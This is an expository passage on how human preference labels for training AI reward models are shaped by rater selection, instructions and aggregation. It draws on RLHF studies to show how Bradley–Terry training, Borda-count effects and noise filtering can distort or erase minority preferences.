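A clustering program will divide raters into as many groups as the developer requests, whether or not the raters form communities. Suppose how often raters choose the rhymed poem follows a single bell curve, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the developer asks for two groups, the program will produce one that chooses the rhymed poem about 66% of the time and another that chooses it about 34% of the time. These groups are the upper and lower halves of one curve, though they might look like two schools of poetry reading.

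A chart of the raters may not show whether they form separate groups either. With ten choices per person, chance alone shifts a rater's observed rate by about 15 percentage points, which is enough to make two real groups, at 66% and 34%, look almost like a single hump.

Held-out prediction is a better test. The developer hides some of each rater's labels and fits two models to the rest, one that sorts raters into groups and one that places each rater on a scale. The model that predicts the hidden labels better is the more useful description. The developer has to compare predicted probabilities rather than count correct predictions, because in the rhyme example both models would predict "rhymed" for the same people and be right about 66% of the time. The two-group model predicts the same 66% for a rater who barely favors rhyme and for one who almost always chooses it, so it misses about 36%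 of the variance between raters.

Neither Mueller and Veinott nor Gürkan and Suchow report a comparison between groups and a scale. Their models select among different numbers of groups, so the results show only that several groups fit better than one. The pattern of answers gives some further evidence. Mueller and Veinott describe the smaller Republican group in the Senate as the more conservative one, yet it took the union's side on at least two votes where the larger group didn't. A single scale of support for unions can't easily explain both facts. A scale can much more easily explain the survey groups that were more positive or more negative about everything.

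The groups should also be stable. A developer can cluster the raters separately on two halves of the comparisons and check whether the same raters end up together. If the groups are just slices of a bell curve, raters near the middle will often switch groups, but those at the ends will not, so moderate stability is weak evidence that the groups are distinct. It is stronger evidence if a new sample of raters divides in the same way.

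For interpretive communities, the most relevant test is whether a group's way of reading carries over to new prompts. If one of the Guatemalan groups believes that contagious diseases need hot remedies and the other believes the opposite, a researcher could predict how each would treat a contagious disease that wasn't on the original list. Similarly, a developer who thinks that one group of raters expects short poems to rhyme could write down that rule, choose new pairs of poems on which the groups should disagree, and collect fresh labels. There should also be kinds of prompt where group membership doesn't predict the labels, since raters who want rhyme in a birthday verse have no obvious reason to agree on a question about tax.

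The original consensus theory can't predict a group's answer about an item that nobody has judged, because it treats each question separately. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, make such predictions using a neural network's numerical descriptions of the items. Their model learns how those descriptions relate to each group's consensus answers, then applies that relation to unjudged items. They tested it on judgments of risk, healthy food, leadership, first impressions and humor, and report that it generalized well to new items.

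Even a successful prediction wouldn't show where the group's reading came from. If raters all want short poems to rhyme, the company may have told them what a good poem looks like.

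## How instructions, training and selection create shared readings

A company influences how its raters read when it decides whom to recruit, whom to keep after a trial, what to teach them and what to do when they disagree. Any of these decisions can make the pool more uniform, so the company partly creates the agreement it later measures. InstructGPT is a useful historical case because OpenAI described many of these decisions.

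### Who gets the job

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 75% were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Recruiting this way excludes anyone who isn't looking for online contract work, including most of the people who would later use such a model.

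Candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic or violent passages, and ranked several responses to the same prompt. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. OpenAI asked this because it couldn't legally hire people by demographic traits. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, with rough cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a grade of 6 for the written replies.

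A ranking test like this screens out careless candidates, along with careful ones who want something different from a response than the researchers do. Selecting labelers this way is common. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how developers check whether labelers agree with one another and keep only those who agree closely with experts.

How much screening raises agreement depends on why the candidates disagree. Suppose the researchers always prefer the popular response, and candidates from the three hypothetical pools pass if they match the researchers on at least 15 of 20 comparisons. In pool B, the large camp scores 20 and the small camp scores 0, so the people who pass agree about everything. In pools A and C, about one candidate in eight passes by luck, and those who pass agree on only 52% of new comparisons. If the researchers belonged to pool B's small camp,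 the same test would remove the majority, and the remaining raters would also agree about everything.

In InstructGPT's case, screening doesn't seem to explain the agreement. The screened labelers agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without screening them, and these labelers agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The second group may have had easier comparisons, so this doesn't show that screening lowers agreement. But a cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers wouldn't have been enough to produce 72.6% agreement between labelers. If two raters each match the researchers on 75% of two-way choices, and their disagreements with the researchers are unrelated, they match each other on only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

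### What raters learn

Raters next learn what the company means by a good answer. OpenAI's instructions covered points as specific as not assuming that "football" means the American game. OpenAI also changed its priorities during the project, telling contractors to put helpfulness first when labeling training data and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Given the same two responses, a contractor could therefore choose one when labeling and the other in the evaluations without any change of taste.

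An instruction can also affect the model in ways that nobody intended. OpenAI had told its contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. In one example, the model discussed the many unpredictable factors involved in firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. (The researchers thought that the pumpkin would probably explode.)

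Researchers also teach raters by example. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they gave Scale AI about 100 example comparisons along with the written instructions. OpenAI's researchers trained the InstructGPT contractors at the start and answered their questions in a shared chat room, where contractors could learn how the researchers would decide borderline cases. The researchers also asked contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so some of the prompts most likely to divide readers never received a label.

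In a calibration round, raters label the same items, compare their answers and clarify the rules. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on irony in tweets. Annotators first sorted 100 tweets into ironic and not ironic with only simple instructions, and their kappa was 0.37. After a discussion, the researchers refined the definition and added an "ambiguous" label. Two experts then labeled the whole dataset with a kappa of 0.92. It is unclear how much the discussion helped, because the definition, the labels, the set of tweets and possibly the annotators had all changed. The extra label also let the experts agree that a tweet was ambiguous instead of forcing them to choose.

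Wan and colleagues compare this kind of labeling with qualitative analysis, in which social scientists sort interviews and other texts into themes. The social scientists hold similar discussions, but they usually apply categories they wrote themselves, revise them as they go, and sometimes keep interpretations that conflict. Hired labelers usually receive fixed categories and have little chance to change them. They learn the project researchers' reading through discussion, but those researchers may learn little about how the labelers read the texts.

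After collecting the labels, a developer can still remove raters who often disagree with the others. This removes people who click at random, but in pool B it would also remove the small camp. Kraus and Kroll list several ways to handle the remaining disagreements, including a majority vote, discussion, a tie-breaking annotator, and dropping the items with the most disagreement.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) describe their own labeling procedure in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, although they labeled research papers and not chatbot responses. Twelve people recorded how papers on language technology described their human annotators. They first used pilot rounds and long group discussions to refine the categories and align their interpretations. At least two people then labeled each paper independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third person decided any they couldn't resolve.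 The independent labels matched 79.2% of the time, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.585, but the final dataset has one answer for every question. It covers 41 of the original 61 papers, because the team dropped papers that were too complicated or for which it couldn't settle the number of annotation tasks.

This procedure suits questions such as whether a paper reports what its annotators earned. If a developer used it on pairs of poems, it would drop some of the pairs that readers disagree about most and record a consensus on the rest.

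### Asking for a belief or supplying one

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how much of the agreement comes from instructions. They distinguished descriptive annotation, in which people give their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which people apply one belief spelled out in the guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

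| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, given a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Answer the same question as the control group, given detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The descriptive group's 73.9% agreement is only about 7 points above the 67% or so that its kappa implies would occur by chance. The control group's short definition didn't raise agreement, so those raters probably relied on their own ideas of hate speech too. Only the detailed guidelines produced high agreement, and because raters were assigned to groups at random, differences in their backgrounds are unlikely to explain the result.

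The prescriptive group largely agreed on which posts were hateful, but similar people who judged for themselves agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. High agreement in a trained rater pool can therefore reflect the training rather than a reading that most users would share. Likewise, demographic groups in a professional pool may give similar labels because they are all following the same guide.

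The experiment was small and dealt with hate speech, so the effect on preference labels could be smaller or larger. It also doesn't show that the guidelines changed how anyone read, because a person can apply the official definition to a post and still privately disagree with the result. This fits Mailloux's distinction between reading and criticism.

Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to choose openly between recording people's beliefs and applying one belief consistently, because data collected without a clear choice does neither. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations mixed the two approaches. They defined good answers in detail, but for borderline cases they told contractors to consider which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A label from such a case could reflect OpenAI's standard or the contractor's own taste.

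Anthropic took an approach closer to the descriptive one in a project that Wan and colleagues use as a case study. Workers tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers and chose the more harmful response in each pair. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Its researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time but didn't filter the data by agreement.

Wan and colleagues imagine three people judging which of two answers to the question "What is card skimming?" is more harmful. One answer describes how thieves copy the details of a credit card, and the other is a one-sentence definition. A social worker picks the detailed answer because it dwells on irresponsible behavior. A lawyer also picks it, but because its illegal information is too explicit. A journalist picks the definition because it contains no warning. Since labels alone wouldn't show that the social worker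 and the lawyer had different reasons, Wan and colleagues recommend paying raters extra to explain their choices and describe their relevant values and experience. They haven't tested this on real raters.

### Whose categories the labels express

Raters may also be trying to give the client what it wants. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on 24 interviews and several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labeling companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia. It found that the labels reflected the clients' categories more than the annotators' own views. In Sofia, annotators marked damage on photographs of cars, and when their work was inconsistent, a coordinator summoned them to what the company's founder called "alignment meetings". In Buenos Aires, annotators took questions to a reviewer, and a question could then go up to the team leader, quality control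 and finally the client. At both companies, annotators usually took their doubts to a superior instead of settling them among themselves.

Clients' influence was clearest when a prospective client asked the Buenos Aires team to count and classify the vehicles entering a gas station without giving them any categories. The team had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Their quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. A preference rater who has learned what the researchers like might do the same, and could then label consistently while personally preferring the other response.

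In a third project, annotators used a short list of labels to sort faces by sex, age and ethnicity. The researchers expected this to be difficult, but the annotator who managed the project insisted that everything was clear. Fish's students were similarly quick to find a religious poem in a list of names. Both groups may have seen what their training had taught them to see, but the annotators also depended on the client for their pay, so obedience could explain much of their agreement.

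Miceli and colleagues chose companies with traditional management because they expected power to be easier to trace there. Their findings may therefore exaggerate the client's influence on freelancers who work alone. Labeling a car door is also not much like choosing between two poems. But the findings still show why a developer shouldn't assume that a label expresses the labeler's own opinion.

### Comparing rater pools from outside

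Readers of a paper often can't tell what its raters learned. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as two people matched each other. For 90.4% of the tasks, the papers explained how the researchers had recruited annotators, but they described annotator training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that researchers may have trained their annotators without reporting it.

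Information about the largest developers is also incomplete. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents on GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that the developers mostly explained the format in which they collected preferences but gave little information about how they chose and trained annotators. Xu and colleagues, citing this audit, add that major developers almost stopped reporting such details after 2022.

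The labels themselves can give some clues. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, neural networks that break a text's numerical representation into features that people can often name. The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Across seven datasets, the paper reports that a small number of readable features account for most of the preference signal.

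Movva and colleagues found that visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A contractor following OpenAI's final evaluation instructions, which put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, would often have to choose the refusal. Reward models trained on the two sets of labels could therefore learn opposite preferences between a refusal and a toxic answer. LMArena's visitors are self-selected and write their own prompts, so the people, the prompts and the lack of instructions could all contribute to the difference. It therefore doesn't show that LMArena votes reflect more authentic preferences.

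Movva and colleagues also relabeled the harmful examples in the LMArena data and report that this improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. The relabeling overruled the visitors' choices, which needs a separate justification. On Community Alignment, they predicted choices better when they gave individual raters their own weights for subjective features, so some personal differences evidently remain even among paid raters.

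### When a trained community is legitimate

Training people to agree is fine when the task has a stated standard. Newspapers teach copy editors a house style, and social media companies need moderators to apply a content policy even if they disagree with it. If a greeting card company tells raters that its verses must rhyme, it can count a vote for goldfish poem B as an error. Fish's account allows this, since he held that members of a community can judge right and wrong by the community's own standards.

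But outsiders need to know the standard. Röttger and colleagues see it as an advantage of prescriptive guidelines that people can read them and dispute the belief they contain. A developer can also check whether raters use the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they relied on for each label, information that most projects lose. If the greeting card company's raters often chose a poem without citing any rule, they would be relying on their own taste, and the company could write a new rule or accept the variation.

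The defense fails when a company trains raters to apply its standard and then presents the results as what people prefer. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by writing that they had aligned InstructGPT to their labelers' preferences and, through the instructions, to their own. They didn't claim that either group was the right source of preferences.

The researchers also checked whether the results held for other raters. The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the trained ones. In another test, they divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups used in training. So the reward models hadn't merely learned the quirks of particular contractors. But the unscreened labelers came from the same vendors, and the group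 left out had passed the same screening and received the same training as the rest.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it. A good result shows only that the model fits those people's judgments, which may not capture what matters. To find out whether users share the raters' reading, a developer would have to ask users to judge some of the same pairs without the raters' guidelines.

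### Principles applied by an AI judge

A developer could try to avoid the problem by writing down principles and having a language model apply them, as in Constitutional AI, but the model still has to interpret them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's principles for Claude. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two, which concerned universal equality and "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

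These figures look worse than ordinary agreement rates because one dissenter out of five is enough to break a consensus. If each verdict is a yes or no, and a five-model panel lacks consensus in half of the conversations, pairs of models agree 70% to 80% of the time on average, similar to InstructGPT's labelers. If the panel lacks consensus in 85% of conversations, pairs agree 49% to 66% of the time, and the low end of that range is no better than tossing a coin.

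The wording of the rules may have added to the disagreement. Anthropic wrote them for choosing between two responses, but He and colleagues turned them into requirements for a single response. For example, it is hard to say whether a recipe for lentil soup shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but it would be easy to choose that recipe over one for poison.

He and colleagues then told the models to interpret the rules using 12 strategies based on legal practice. For example, a narrow reading keeps to the words of a rule, while a broad one considers its purpose. Without a strategy, the models tended to read broadly, though less so for some rules. For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule about not making unsupported assumptions about the user, but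 only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

This supports part of Fish's account, because the same rule led to different verdicts depending on the model's strategy. A developer can write a strategy down, but an instruction to read broadly also needs interpreting, and whoever chooses it has already decided some of the disputed cases. He and colleagues also developed a program that rewrites a rule to reduce disagreement among simulated readers, much as researchers revise guidelines after a calibration round. Both methods made the models' verdicts more consistent, but neither can show that users, or the people who wrote the rule, would accept the reading the models settled on.

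A developer who uses a single AI judge might never notice that the principles can be read in more than one way. The labels could be perfectly consistent because one model made them all, and the developer would have settled how to read the principles just by choosing that model. If several models and some people applied the same principle to the same pairs of responses, their disagreements would at least show which cases depend on the reader.

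## What happens when mixed labels train one reward model

If raters share a reading and disagree only by mistake, combining their labels brings a reward model's scores closer to what they all think. But combining labels from two groups with different readings can produce a ranking that neither group holds.

### When more raters help

Suppose raters share a standard for poems, and each independently picks the better of two poems 60% of the time. A majority vote is right about 68% of the time with five raters, 85% with 25, and 98% with 101. A reward model trained on single labels for many similar pairs benefits in much the same way, because independent errors tend to cancel out.

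Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the raters share. If grand vocabulary impresses them so much that each picks the worse poem 60% of the time, a majority vote among 25 of them is wrong about 85% of the time.

Adding raters also doesn't settle a disagreement between two opposed camps. If the camps make up 60% and 40% of the pool, a developer can estimate the larger camp's share to within about 19 percentage points with 25 raters, and to within about 2 with 2,500. The developer learns the size of each camp more precisely, but not which camp has the better reading.

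### A third goldfish poem

When raters compared only the two goldfish poems, the 60–40 split put poem A ahead by 0.41. Suppose the raters also see a poem C that doesn't rhyme at all. Sixty raters want as much rhyme as possible, so they rank A first, B second and C third. The other forty find couplets childish but enjoy an occasional rhyme, so they rank B first, C second and A third. Poem A therefore beats both B and C 60–40.

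If the developer collects equal numbers of labels on the three pairs and fits one Bradley–Terry model, poem B comes first.

| Poem | Wins against the other two | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.2 | 0 |

The fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time. Its predictions for the other two pairs are also off by about 18 percentage points, because no three scores can reproduce all three splits. Shirali and colleagues note more generally that a formula can describe every individual's choices and still fail to describe the population's.

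Reinforcement learning can make the assistant write one response almost every time, even if that response scores only slightly higher than the others. In an idealized version of this step, training multiplies the assistant's original chance of writing a response by exp(k × score), then rescales the chances so they add up to one. The constant k sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If the assistant originally wrote the three poems equally often and k is 10, it ends up writing poem B about 95% of the time.

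### Why average win rates decide the order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this is how preference learning behaves in general when there is hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. The fitted scores then rank responses by Borda count, which here is a response's average win rate against the alternatives.

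*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), gives a short proof that the scores rank responses by their actual average win rates. Training adjusts each score until the response's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so its average predicted win rate is higher, and therefore so is its actual one.

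The proof assumes that the developer knows how the whole population splits on every pair and that each response's score can be adjusted independently. Real datasets often have only two responses per prompt, and a reward model uses the same parameters to score all of them. Borda count is therefore more useful as a guide to what training tends to do than as an exact prediction.

The average covers only the opponents in the data, so the ranking depends on which responses the developer samples. In the poem example, B leads only if poem C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. If the developer's model produced many slight variations on A and B, A would rank first again, even though no rater had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce such near-duplicates.

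The result also depends on how the developer combines the labels. If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair, poem A wins, because a response's rank now depends on how many of these majority votes it wins (the Copeland rule in voting theory). But the training data then look as if all hundred raters preferred A to B, even though forty disagreed.

Raters could also manipulate the result. If the sixty who favor A falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, which puts A first at 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that preference learning gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport. Paid raters seldom know enough about one another to try it, but an organized group of volunteers might.

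Sharing parameters across responses can even make a reward model contradict a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats reward model training as a voting rule that should, among other requirements, respect unanimous preferences. For example, suppose all raters prefer a 20-word answer to a 10-word one, and both to a 100-word one. A reward model that scored answers only by length, with a fixed bonus or penalty per word, would learn to penalize words and rank the 10-word answer first. Real reward models use far more than length, so they should make such mistakes less often, but Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that the problem extends to richer models.

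### Compromise or distortion

There is a good case for poem B, because forty raters rank it first and sixty rank it second, whereas forty rank A last. Borda count tends to favor responses that few people strongly object to, which may be what a company wants from an assistant that serves everyone. Halpern and colleagues also give the classic objection that Borda count can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

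Whether B is the better choice depends on how strongly the raters prefer one poem to the other, and the labels don't record that. Suppose the sixty would rate A 10 out of 10 and B 9, while the forty would rate A 0 and B 10. B then averages 9.4 and A averages 6. The labels would be the same if the sixty rated A 10 and B 1, and the forty rated A 0 and B 2, but B would then average 1.4 while A still averaged 6.

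Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fixed procedure can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also show that ordinary training does recover it when, broadly, hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. Raters' careless mistakes may meet this condition, but the disagreement between the two groups of poem readers doesn't, because their opinions of A vary much more than their opinions of B.

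Their example of a harmful result is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. Average satisfaction would rise by 3.2 points, yet four in five users would vote against mentioning it.

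### How far average welfare can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that training achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the value they could have had. In their model, each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by a Bradley–Terry formula applied to their own values. A constant, β, sets how reliably people choose the response they value more.

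Even a perfect method loses something, because a vote can't fully reflect how much a person cares. Suppose β is 5 and 20% of users value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 80% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first group chooses that response 99% of the time and the second group 38% of the time, so the response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The others also split 50–50 with each other. The labels make all the responses look equally good, although the first has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08.

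When β is 5, the formulas in *Distortion of AI Alignment* imply that no method using one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 if there are many possible responses. Standard RLHF has a worse guarantee, but its distortion can't exceed about 6.4 if training can select any response.

That limit no longer holds when developers keep the assistant fairly close to its earlier behavior, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which raters mostly compare each of two responses with a third that the assistant almost never writes, so their scores mainly reflect how each did against the third. Training can then favor a response that a tiny minority loves over one that most people mildly like, even though the mildly liked response has a far higher average value.

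An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee in all of these settings. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average. In the poem example it would choose A, which would be a poor choice if the sixty liked B nearly as much as A, so a better worst-case guarantee doesn't mean a better result every time. These cases are constructed, so they don't show how much welfare is lost with real assistants.

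### Labels from two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested mixed labels on HH-RLHF. For half of its comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half they chose the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

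| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer above the safe one | Matches raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. The combined model did fail more often than the model trained only on harmlessness labels, but it failed half as often as the one trained only on helpfulness labels. A developer would probably want harmlessness to decide dangerous requests and helpfulness to decide the rest, but the combined model fell between the two standards. The labels differed because the raters' instructions differed, so the experiment shows what happens when criteria are mixed but doesn't show that raters belong to different communities.

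### Confident scores on divided pairs

A reward model could at least give close scores to two responses when raters disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models do this by training them on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with the majority's label for each pair and once with every rater's label. To measure how decisive each model was on new pairs, they averaged the probability it gave to the response it scored higher, which is always at least 0.5.

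| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Raters significantly preferred opposite sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| Most raters called a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels predicted a winner as confidently when raters' preferences diverged as when they agreed. Training on all labels lowered its confidence on all pairs, but it still didn't separate the two kinds. The HelpSteer2 models were slightly less confident when preferences diverged. The models had learned to identify ties to some extent, but not strong disagreement between raters.

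Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a small score gap could identify diverging pairs. If it could, a randomly chosen diverging pair would usually have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. On MultiPref, this happened 46% of the time with majority labels and 44% with all labels, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. On HelpSteer2, it happened 48% to 49% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula can represent a 60–40 split, so it doesn't explain this failure by itself. Predicting from the text which new pairs will divide people is harder. The models were built on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and trained on only about 10,000 pairs, so a larger model with more data might do better. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did somewhat better on the same data, so the text does hold some clues.

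AI feedback has the same problem. An AI judge that could declare ties picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs where raters diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. In a set of real user requests, Zhang and colleagues found 21 prompts where the dispute was whether to comply or refuse, and the judge always scored compliance higher.

### Treating disagreement as noise

Many researchers want to remove disagreement from preference data because they see much of it as error. Raters do get tired, click carelessly or lack the expertise to notice a mistake. A reward model can memorize these errors, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to exploit them.

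*PORT* (2026), which weights individual words and word fragments differently, reviews several ways to reduce the damage. Filtered DPO scores both responses with an existing reward model and drops the pair if the preferred response doesn't score far enough above the other. wDPO limits the influence of pairs that look like outliers. Filtering by score gap may remove careless labels on close pairs, but the MultiPref results suggest that it would keep many pairs that divide raters, because their gaps are just as large.

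*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate filter, SelectiveRM. It compares each label with the model's current scores for similar responses and excludes the worst-fitting labels from training. The share it excludes matches the estimated share of wrong labels.

SelectiveRM works well against the kind of error it was tested on. Pan and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in three datasets, then measured how well different methods predicted the unflipped test labels. SelectiveRM had the lowest mean squared error on all three, ahead of 15 other noise-reduction methods. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, its error was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training. Chatbots trained with its rewards also resisted jailbreaks slightly better.

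*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses random flips to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", as if these were the same. Random flips simulate careless clicking but not differences in how people read, because a subjective label usually has a pattern, which other people may share.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM assumes correct labels are more consistent with similar examples than wrong ones are, and that systematic noise could make the method fail. A minority camp's labels are also systematic, so SelectiveRM could discard them in pool B.

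### What 39% noise can mean

Before testing SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab to estimate how many labels in five public datasets were wrong. Cleanlab is a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 39% of the examples in HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600) and 48% in SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. In the other three datasets, it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%.

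The 39% can't be the share of choices that raters got wrong at random. If it were, even a perfect model would match only 61% of the labels on new pairs, but the model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on helpfulness labels matched 72.6% of them. So at most 27% of the helpfulness labels could be mistakes. For the overall rate to reach 39%, about half of the harmlessness labels would have to be wrong, making them no better than coin tosses. Yet a model trained on those labels preferred the safe answer for 96% of the jailbreaks.

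A more likely explanation is that SelectiveRM treats each response as a separate example, labeled good or bad, while raters in HH-RLHF only said which of two responses was better. If both were good, one still gets the label "bad", and Cleanlab may flag it even though the rater made no mistake. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests this could be common. In a sample of 49,388 HH-RLHF pairs, an AI filter classified the rejected response as safe 87% of the time. Raters had often rejected these responses for being less helpful.

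Noise estimates also depend on what the researcher wants the labels to measure. Cleanlab flagged only 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF when Pan and colleagues used the dataset's harm-severity ratings. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, and discarded 84% of the pairs it took from the same dataset. In most of the discarded pairs, both responses were unsafe and raters had chosen the safer one.

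Estimating noise from whole comparisons would remove the problem of relative labels, but it couldn't identify mistakes. A program that flags unexpected labels would report about 40% noise in all three hypothetical pools, although only the raters in pool A ever change their minds.

Correcting for label noise can erase a minority view when the disagreement is real. If a share e of labels is flipped at random, the standard correction estimates the true split as (observed − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.39, it turns a 60–40 split into about 95–5. That would be badly wrong if the raters have two different preferences, though it would be right if they share one and label very carelessly.

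In a later paper, *CleanRM*, much the same team (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges part of this difficulty. They write that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to determine how noisy they are. Their method therefore also uses a small set of clean labels, which could come from experts or repeated labeling. The method corrects every other label toward this set, so the source of the clean labels matters. In one of their examples, one response gives practical help and the other offers empathy. They accept that both are appropriate and that neither quality always matters more, but they assume that the true preference is for practical help and count a vote for empathy as noise.

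A company that has made practical help its standard could accept this, but one that wants to know what people prefer would first need to have new raters judge a sample of the flagged HH-RLHF comparisons twice and check whether they choose the flagged response both times.

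## Reward models that keep group differences, and when they should

If raters disagree about a pair of responses and each makes the same choice when shown the pair again, their disagreement is stable, and a single score per response can't represent it. Researchers have designed reward models that store more than one score per response, and the designs need different kinds of labels.

| Design | What it stores | What it needs |
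|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | An average and a spread for each response | Several labels per pair, preferably with the strength of each preference |
| Group scores | One score per group, and a rule for combining them | Known groups, or enough labels to infer them |
| Calibrated set | Several complete reward models, each with a weight | The share of raters on each side of a pair |
| User scores | A separate score for each user | Labels or other information from that user |

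### A range of scores for each response

Zhang and colleagues replaced the single score with a bell curve. Its center is the response's average score, and its width reflects how much raters disagree. During training, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted label. A difference of less than 0.5 either way counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one.

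Suppose the average difference favors goldfish poem A by 0.4. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 63% of raters will call a tie, 37% will choose A and almost nobody will choose B. If the standard deviation is 1.5, it predicts that 47% will choose A, 27% will choose B and the rest will call a tie. Training adjusts the averages and standard deviations until the predictions fit the labels.

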